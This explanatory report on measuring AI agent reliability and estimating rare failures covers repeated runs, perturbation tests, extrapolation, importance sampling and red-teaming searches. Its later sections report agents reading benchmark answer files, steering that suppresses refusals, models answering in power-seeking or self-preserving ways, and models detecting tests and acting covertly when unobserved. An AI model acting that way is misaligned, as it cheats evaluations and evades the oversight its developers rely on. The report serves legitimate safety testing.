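Testing and repairing also bring diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, testers needed 6,380 units of running time to reach an estimated 289 units between failures. Reaching 1,054 units between failures took 74,364 units of running time, so nearly twelve times the testing made the system less than four times as reliable. Testers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of all faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000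 years of operation.

Having several systems do the same work and taking a majority vote may not get round the limit, because the systems can fail on the same inputs. If three runs of an agent each fail on 1% of orders, two or more will fail together on about 0.03% of orders when the failures are independent, but on 1% when all three fail on the same orders. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and far more versions failed together than would be expected if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others, so an input that one version fails on is probably hard for the others too.

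Software can still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But that evidence came from many switches in service, and no test could have supplied it beforehand. Developers have to extrapolate if they want a pre-release estimate for failures too rare to show up in tests.

### Repeating the same task

Running a task repeatedly shows whether its failures are due to chance. Two measures summarise the results. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. The desktop agent described earlier had a pass@10 of about 0.78 and a pass^10 of about 0.36.

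A tester who has run a task more than k times can use all the runs to estimate pass^k. If nine of ten runs succeed, 84 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 84 ÷ 120, or 0.70.

Suppose two refund agents both succeed in 90% of runs. Agent A always fails on the same tenth of orders and never on the rest, while Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on each order.

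| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | almost 1 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Two runs of the same order disagree | never | 18% of orders |

Agent B's pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 0.43. Retrying helps only with Agent B, and only if the first failure is detected. With Agent A, the shop could instead identify the bad orders and send them to a person.

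Running 29 different orders once each gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure from either Agent A or Agent B. Running one order 29 times gives the same chance with Agent B but only a 10% chance with Agent A, because the tester would have to pick an order that Agent A fails on. However, a tester who runs each order only once can't tell which agent is which.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University based a broader comparison of 15 models on repeated runs. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

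| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action in the same proportions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay similar |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with injected faults, divided by normal accuracy |
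| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes receive higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close each confidence score is to the actual result |
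| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when the agent does break a rule |

The outcome score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if all the runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score measures only consistency, so an agent that fails every run also scores 1.

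The February 2026 preprint used a different formula, which contained an error. The formula divided the variation between runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it calculated variation with a method meant for estimating a wider population from a sample, which inflates it by a factor of K ÷ (K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, any disagreement gave a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the software raised to 0. A task with four successes in five therefore got the same score as one with three. The corrected formula divides the variation observed in the runs themselves by 0.25, the maximum for any pass/fail task. Outcome scores from the preprint are not comparable with the current ones.

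Even the corrected score is too high on average when there are few runs. Agent B's true value is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, but with five runs per order its average score would be about 0.71, because five runs often agree by chance.

An AI judge built on GPT-4o reads each trajectory and rates the severity of any problems from 0 to 10. These ratings are converted into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Each task with a violation gets the weight of its worst violation. The harm severity metric is 1 minus the average weight across only these tasks, so tasks without violations don't raise the score. A combined safety score can still look reassuring when an agent breaks rules. One agent on the tracker scores 0.97 overall, yet it broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, slightly above medium.

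In the study, each model attempted every task from two benchmarks five times. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions, which require browsing, handling files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In the airline tasks, the agent changes bookings or issues refunds, and the test compares the final database with the correct one. The temperature was zero wherever the model allowed it, so the consistency scores may be higher than an agent would achieve at ordinary settings.

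The models date from March 2024 to May 2026. OpenAI's are GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.5. Google's are Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's are Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The tracker has no newer models, although all three companies have since released stronger ones.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Agents generally chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Across the tracker's 15 agents, consistency scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the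 mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order.

Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at recognising which tasks they have failed. The agents' discrimination scores, which measure this second ability, range from 0.54 to 0.75, and random guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent gets 80% of tasks right but scores 0.54, so its confidence would be almost useless for finding its failures. On safety, recent models break fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation on τ-bench.

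The benchmarks limit what these results can show about rare failures. By the rule of three, a sample of 26 tasks can't be relied on to include a kind of task that makes up less than about 11% of airline requests. Five runs per task can also miss failures, since an agent that fails a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five. The study was designed to compare models, and it suits that purpose better than deciding whether to release one. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only one harness per benchmark, and a different one might have changed the scores.

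Benchmarks can also have faults. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so the study kept only 26. On GAIA, the Princeton team found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer, identify the benchmark from folder names, and find copies of the answers online. It blocked all three. It also found that every task with an Excel file had failed because a piece of software was missing. This was a partial failure of the test, but anyone looking only at the average score would have blamed the agent.

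### Changing the wording, the data and the tools

A *perturbation test* makes a small change that should not affect the correct result, then checks whether the agent still succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues changed three things in their tests.

To vary the wording, they had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. Agents differed more in how well they handled these rewordings than the other two changes. The tracker's wording scores range from 0.76 to 0.96, and performance dropped more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest this is because an airline request leads to only a few valid actions however the customer phrases it, while misreading a research question can lead an agent to run a different search.

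Reworded instructions need checking because they may not be equivalent to the original. One of the study's published examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. A version that left out a condition would instead make a good agent look fragile.

Changes to data formats imitate a routine software update. The study's changes included renaming fields, such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber", writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM, and wrapping replies in an extra layer of structure. For the refund agent, an important case would be a database that starts writing 4 March as 03/04 instead of 04/03. The agent might then read the date as 3 April, treat the purchase as a month more recent than it is, and accept a late return without raising an error.

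Most agents scored close to 1 when the researchers injected tool faults, but few of those faults reached the agents. The test selected 20% of tool calls for a fault. In the published code, the software around the tool then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. Only about one selected call in ten still fails, so the agent sees a fault in roughly 2% of its calls. Nine-tenths of the faults are also obvious, such as timeouts and error messages. Truncated, garbled and empty replies together reach the agent in about one call in 500. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent would notice a tool quietly returning wrong data, and testers who care about silent failures should inject such replies much more often.

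Testers should also compare results task by task. The study's robustness scores divide one average by another, so if a rewording breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others, the score is still a perfect 1. Some of those changes will be luck, because an agent that fails at random would produce different results even with the original wording, so the comparison needs several runs of both versions.

### Dividing a fixed budget

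Rabanser and colleagues give no rule for dividing a test budget between more tasks, more repeats and more variations, but a probability calculation can help with the choice. Suppose a share q of tasks can trigger a failure, and each run of such a task fails with probability r. If the tester runs a randomly chosen task K times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is q × (1 − (1 − r)^K). With T randomly chosen tasks, each run K times, the chance is 1 − [1 − q × (1 − (1 − r)^K)]^T.

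The table applies this to a budget of 3,000 runs and two failures that each affect 1 run in 1,000 overall. One occurs in half the runs of 1 task in 500, while the other can occur on any task.

| Use of 3,000 runs | Chance of seeing the concentrated failure | Chance of seeing the scattered failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tasks, 1 run each | 95% | 95% |
| 600 tasks, 5 runs each | 69% | 95% |
| 100 tasks, 30 runs each | 18% | 95% |

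Spreading the runs over more tasks, instead of repeating the same ones, never lowers the chance of catching at least one failure and often raises it a lot. Repeats are still useful for showing whether a failure is intermittent, providing the baseline for perturbation tests, and separately estimating the failure rate on a task where even an occasional mistake would be serious. They also take less work than new tasks, each of which needs a correct answer that somebody has verified. The errors in τ-bench show how often these answers are wrong.

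A shop with 3,000 runs to spend on its refund agent might divide them as follows. The last column gives the failure rates that could be ruled out with 95% confidence if no failures were found.

| Runs | Use | Failures it exposes | What a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Different orders, once each | Edge-case failures | An order type that always fails and makes up over 0.2% of orders |
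| 500 | 50 high-value orders, ten times each | Intermittent failures | A failure rate above 26% on any particular order, or 0.6% if all 50 are equally at risk |
| 700 | 100 orders, each with three rewordings, two data format changes and two tool faults | Sensitivity to wording, data and tools | A change that breaks over 3% of orders |
| 300 | Follow-up of suspected failures | The condition that triggers a failure | Depends on the failure |

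These proportions are only an example. A shop whose customers all use the same web form can devote fewer runs to rewording, and one that is about to replace its database should devote more to data formats.

The follow-up runs are worth reserving because a single failure shows very little. Suppose the agent refunds too much on an order paid partly by gift card. The tester repeats the order ten times. If all ten fail, the failure is unlikely to be due to chance, and the tester can change one detail at a time by removing the gift card, returning both items instead of one, or rewriting the message. If changing a detail makes the failure disappear, that detail is part of the cause, and the tester can look for other orders that share it.

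A shop can also give risky orders a larger share of its test runs than they have of real orders. If gift-card orders are 2% of real orders, a random sample of 1,500 contains only about 30 of them. The shop might include 300 instead, but it must then correct for the imbalance. Suppose 30 of the 300 gift-card runs fail, and 6 of the other 1,200. The raw failure rate is 36 in 1,500, or 2.4%. Weighting each group by its share of real orders gives 2% × 10% + 98% × 0.5%, or about 0.7%. The shop should also report the 10% rate for gift-card orders, since that is the rate those customers will experience.

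## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If the refund agent passes 3,000 varied test runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three, which would mean 1,000 wrong refunds in a year with a million orders. More runs would lower that limit, but two statistical methods can estimate rarer failures with a practical number of runs. *Extrapolation* measures how close the agent comes to failing on each test input and uses the worst results to predict the risk of failure across a larger number of inputs. *Importance sampling* deliberately makes failures more common during testing, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for this. Researchers have applied both methods mainly to single answers from language models, and both become harder to use when an agent takes many steps.

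### Elicitation probability

A test run shows only whether the agent failed that time. Suppose the refund agent handles two orders correctly in a test, but would refund the first twice in 1 run out of 100 and the second twice in 1 run out of a billion. These chances are the orders' elicitation probabilities for a double payment. A tester who knows them can tell that the first order is riskier without seeing either one fail.

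*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to define three risks for a model that will receive n queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability of any query. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ).

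Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 orders has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found high aggregate risk in sets where no single query was especially dangerous. Often, though, much of the risk comes from a few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and their method forecasts those probabilities.

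### Extending a straight line

The tester first estimates the elicitation probability p of each test query and converts it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, 0.01% becomes −2.22, 0.1% becomes −1.93 and 50% becomes 0.37.

The tester then takes only the ten highest scores and, for each score ψ, estimates S(ψ), the share of all queries that score higher than ψ. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is roughly 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. The tester fits the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten points by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

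The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which log S is almost a straight line at high scores.

To make a forecast, the tester finds the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. At that score, log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b) ÷ a. The paper mistakenly prints log n − b instead of log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign. Finally, the tester converts the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

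Suppose the shop tests 1,000 orders, and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 0.01% for the worst order in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. Then a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4. For 100,000 orders, log n is 11.5, so Q is about −1.36. The worst order should therefore lead to a double payment in about 2% of runs. The formula with the wrong sign would give 99%.

| Number of orders | Elicitation probability of the worst order | Basis |
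|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. Using the score for a 5% probability, about one order in 800,000 should exceed 5%. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a large set of queries, drawing most elicitation probabilities from the test results and the rarest ones from the line.

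### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely four models were to reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all long since replaced. Another model generated 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers used small sets of these queries to forecast what would happen on much larger sets, whose results they had also measured.

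Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. For worst-query risk across all the misuse settings, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000, the share was 72%. In those settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

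The average error across these settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because forecasts differed from the true risk by less than two percentage points on average.

The researchers also simplified the measurement. They usually calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than sampling many answers. This takes a single calculation but ignores all other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 answers per query and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although some curves were not straight.

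In the experiment closest to agent behaviour, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Choosing an answer on a test is much simpler than acting through tools, and the researchers caution that the model's answers may not predict its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

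Schwarzer and Niekum identify three sources of error in these forecasts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in a line assumed to be straight can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of input missing from the test set makes it too low. Suppose one order in 5,000 combines a gift card with a foreign currency, and the refund agent usually gets these orders wrong. A test of 1,000 orders has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 real orders will contain about 20. A line fitted to a test without them would describe only the safer orders.

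Real prompts can have this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum used user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues generated the queries about each substance by giving one model a single instruction, so their query sets were probably more uniform than real traffic.

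### Making failures more common

The shop in the previous section tested gift-card orders more often than they occur, then weighted the results by their share of real orders. Importance sampling can apply the same correction to a model's outputs.

The tester draws samples from a *proposal model*, an altered version of the target model that fails more often. Each failed output x receives the weight p(x) ÷ q(x), where p(x) is the target model's probability of producing that output and q(x) is the proposal's. A good output counts as zero. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of samples:

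rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if output i is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the target can.

Suppose the target fails in 1 sample out of 10,000. A tester who draws 500 ordinary samples has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. Now suppose a proposal makes every possible failure exactly 1,000 times as likely, so it fails 10% of the time. Its 500 samples will contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which is the true rate. Because the number of failures varies from one test to the next, the estimate has a relative standard error of √(0.9 ÷ 50), or about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need about 556,000 samples to be that precise.

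*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) builds its proposals with *activation steering*, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it runs. The average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones gives a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less often.

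Too much steering would make the proposal fail in ways that the target rarely does. The researchers therefore blend the steered model's token probabilities with the target's, and can switch to the target alone after a certain number of tokens. They try many combinations of these settings on a tenth of the queries and choose the one they estimate is closest to an ideal proposal, which would always fail and would produce each kind of failure in the same proportions as the target.

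The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. This reduction is far smaller than the factor of about 1,100 in the toy case, partly because real proposals amplify some failures more than others. The comparison also included only queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained at least one failure. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one failure on average, so the reference values for the rarest failures were very imprecise.

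### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. None of the requests used special tricks to get around that training. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable token, then drew 10,000 answers at random. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model picks the most probable tokens | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
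|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each request gets one answer, but their results differ by ten percentage points when each request gets 10,000 answers. Both models are small, so these percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

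Even rare mistakes by the judge matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate. If mistakes were equally likely for every model, they could account for at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. People testing agents have the same problem. A check that raises a false alarm in 1 run out of 10,000 can't measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 unless a person confirms each failure.

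Even an accurate estimate applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

The researchers combined importance sampling with extreme value theory to estimate risk across many wordings. They used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they describe the split as random, so most requests in the larger group probably had a close paraphrase in the smaller one. Predicting the risk of unfamiliar requests would be harder.

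### When the weights mislead

A proposal can produce many failures and still give a bad estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) separates the error due to how rarely the proposal fails from the error due to how unevenly it amplifies different failures. If the proposal fails at rate r, the relative error over N samples is √((1 − r + D) ÷ (rN)), where D measures the unevenness. In the toy case, D was zero.

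Suppose instead that half of the refund agent's failures are double payments and half are refunds to the wrong card. Double payments occur in 9.99% of samples from the proposal, but wrong-card refunds occur in only 0.01%. A set of 500 samples will then contain about 50 double payments, all with the same weight, and probably no wrong-card refunds. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and nothing in the data will look suspicious. In about one test in 20, a wrong-card refund does appear, and its weight is so large that the estimate jumps to roughly ten times the true rate. D is about 249, and the relative error is 224% instead of 13%.

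Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the proposal with a reward for getting closer to the failure and a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The reward does not have to match the failure exactly. For a failure in which an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest rewarding any delete command, since the failure cannot happen without one. The reward must cover every important route to the failure, because the penalty cannot restore a route that training has neglected.

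The researchers tested the method on simple events whose true probabilities they could calculate closely, such as a particular word appearing in a short text. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, each estimate used 128 samples after training, and 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth. Including training, the method needed over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling. When three particular words had to appear in any order, it needed at most 11 times less, and for the more common combinations it needed more computation than ordinary sampling. The research is meant for agents, but the models tested were small (up to 2.6 billion parameters) and wrote at most 50 tokens.

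*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal model and generates text only with the original model. At intervals, the method shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, based on the model's internal activity. For an agent, this would mean pausing runs that seem more likely to fail and continuing each one several times, so the tester would also need to copy the state of the database and every other tool at that point.

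### Long runs and real tools

In principle, importance sampling extends easily to agents. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations but have not tested it. The total weight is the product of the weights for the model's turns. The simulated user's replies do not affect the weight, because they depend only on what the user has read, not on which model wrote it. The same should be true of tool results.

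Small differences in probability multiply over a run. Suppose the target's and the proposal's probabilities typically differ by 10% at each token, randomly in either direction. The weights will typically vary by a factor of about 3 after 100 tokens, and by a factor of about 20,000 after 10,000 tokens, a modest length for an agent's run. A handful of runs will then dominate the estimate.

*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the same instability in training language models on long sequences, and says that developers usually avoid it by correcting each token separately. This approximation can be good enough for training, but it does not give a valid failure rate.

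Testers can keep the weights under control by using the proposal only for a critical decision, such as whether to check for an earlier refund, and the original model everywhere else. This covers only failures that start at that decision. Testers can also leave irrelevant text out of the weights. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) does this for models that write code, using the approximate probability of the finished program but not of the reasoning that led to it. For the refund agent, the relevant text would be its tool calls.

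Many testers cannot use these methods. Activation steering requires the model's weights, which the developers of the strongest commercial models do not release. The correction requires token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. A business that uses a model through such a service would have to ask the developer to apply the methods.

Extrapolation requires only repeated runs, but many of them. The tester has to reset the database before each run so that every attempt at an order starts from the same state. Running 1,000 orders 100 times each would take 100,000 runs and cost $10,000 at ten cents a run. Even then, an order that fails in 1 run out of 1,000 has a 90% chance of showing no failures in its 100 runs, and fitting the line requires ten orders with measurable failure probabilities. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by stopping early on queries that are unlikely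 to be among the worst.

A different risk score can reduce this burden. Schwarzer and Niekum applied extrapolation to a simple agent that moves through a grid and must avoid traps. They scored each layout by how far the agent fell short of the best possible result, which is informative even when the agent does not fail outright. They made many-trap layouts so rare that a test set of 96 layouts usually contained none, and then trained the agent to make its worst results easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about as much as training the agent to perform better did. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

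Importance sampling is also risky because it causes failures deliberately, which is partly why Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation. An agent steered towards failure could send money or delete files, whereas a steered chatbot only produces harmful text. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests accidentally reached real organisations. If those tests had used importance sampling, the proposal model would have been designed to misbehave.

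### Choosing unusual inputs instead

Testers can avoid most of these problems by leaving the agent unchanged and sampling its inputs unevenly. Each input's weight is then its share of real use divided by its share of the test. Calculating this weight requires no token probabilities, and the weight doesn't depend on the length of the run.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be varied. Failures were heavily concentrated in particular values. In one problem, 82% of the errors by a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The method starts with random variations, then chooses the values that appear in failures more often in the next round. It also keeps some random variations so that no answer's weight in the estimate becomes extremely large. In the best case,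 it needed 156 times fewer answers than random testing for the same precision.

A shop could do the same with payment method, currency, number of items and age of the order. But the search can only begin once some failures have appeared, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few. Their largest savings came when they took a majority vote over many answers, which removes random errors and leaves the ones tied to particular inputs. The method would help little if failures were scattered randomly across inputs.

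Robotics researchers already use importance sampling for systems that act over many steps. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot controller that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. Ordinary testing would take about 280,000 runs to collect 100 failures, so the researchers chose risky situations more often and weighted the results to correct for this. Each run had a single weight if they changed only the starting situation, but if they intervened at every step, the weights multiplied, as they do for tokens.

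All these estimates depend on knowing what real inputs look like. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Replaying past conversations can make tests more like real use. Agents with memory complicate the estimates further because one task can affect the next, so *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes them from its reliability model.

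### Automated searches for failures

A developer can also use software to search for failures directly. In automated red teaming, one model proposes inputs, observes how the target responds, and refines the inputs that come closest to causing a failure. Other methods adjust a prompt token by token or train the target to reveal a behaviour.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) states that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Suppose a search tries 10,000 unusual orders and finds 40 that cause a double payment. The search chose its orders for being likely to fail, so 0.4% is not the failure rate for customers' orders. Customers might place an order that causes a double payment every day or never. Jones and colleagues add that a search can also miss failures by looking at the wrong kind of input or getting stuck on a poor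 solution.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) searches for unusual outputs by repeatedly editing a model's answer and accepting or rejecting each edit. Yang and colleagues tested this method on events with known probabilities. It found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with more computation than their own method used.

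A search for failures can also estimate their rate if it records what fraction of cases it keeps at each step. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a technique called subset simulation. Suppose a tester wants to know how often the refund agent overpays by more than $500. The tester runs 100 random orders and finds that the worst 10% overpay by at least, say, $5. Small random changes to those ten orders produce a new set of 100, all of which must also reach $5. Repeating this process might raise the threshold to $50 and then to $200. If 20% of the fourth set exceed $500, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. This takes about 400 runs, while ordinary testing would need 5,000 on average to see one such failure.

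The technique requires a failure with degrees of severity, such as an overpayment, which can be large or small. Deleting a database has no such degrees, and a run in which an agent doesn't delete it may not show how close the agent came to doing so. Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long answers, whose severity is easy to measure. They needed only the models' answers, so they could include the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some estimates took as few as 200 queries. However, they generated the prompts from random combinations of tokens, and they describe the results as a way of comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

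Extrapolation can also help testers decide how to spend a search budget. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who can generate attacks with either a cheap model or a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. Forecasts from a small trial identified the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

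Once a search has found a failure, the shop can estimate how often it occurs. The shop works out which condition triggers the failure, counts how many past orders meet that condition, and reruns the agent on a sample of those orders. If one order in 2,000 combines a gift card with a partial return, and the agent gets 30% of those wrong, this failure affects about 1.5 orders in 10,000. Adding up the rates of all known failures, without counting any order twice, gives a minimum for the overall failure rate, because the search may have missed others.

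## Rehearsing on real use and releasing in stages

The shop can also replay its past orders with a new version of the refund agent before any customer uses it, and then release that version to a small share of customers first. Real requests contain combinations that no tester thought of, so both steps can expose edge cases that a written test set leaves out.

### Why test sets miss what users do

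Most test sets consist of tasks that people wrote, generated with a model or picked for being difficult, so they can include only situations those people have imagined. Until a customer pastes in a competitor's refund policy and asks the agent to match it, nobody at the shop will write a test for that.

The mix of tasks in tests also differs from real use. OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts", which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its rate for harassment in ordinary ChatGPT traffic was about 0.06%. A score on hard cases can show whether one model handles them better than another, but it is a poor guide to how often users will see a failure.

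Models can also recognise many tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

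*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models the same kind of question about a more varied set of chats and coding sessions. It measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of three large companies did better than its predecessors.

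Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' explicit statements about being tested have limited effect on their behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. Models can also do harm when they mistake a real setting for a simulated one, as Claude models did with real organisations' systems.

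Testers usually look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers examined six models and could partly separate test prompts from real-use prompts by each model's internal activity.

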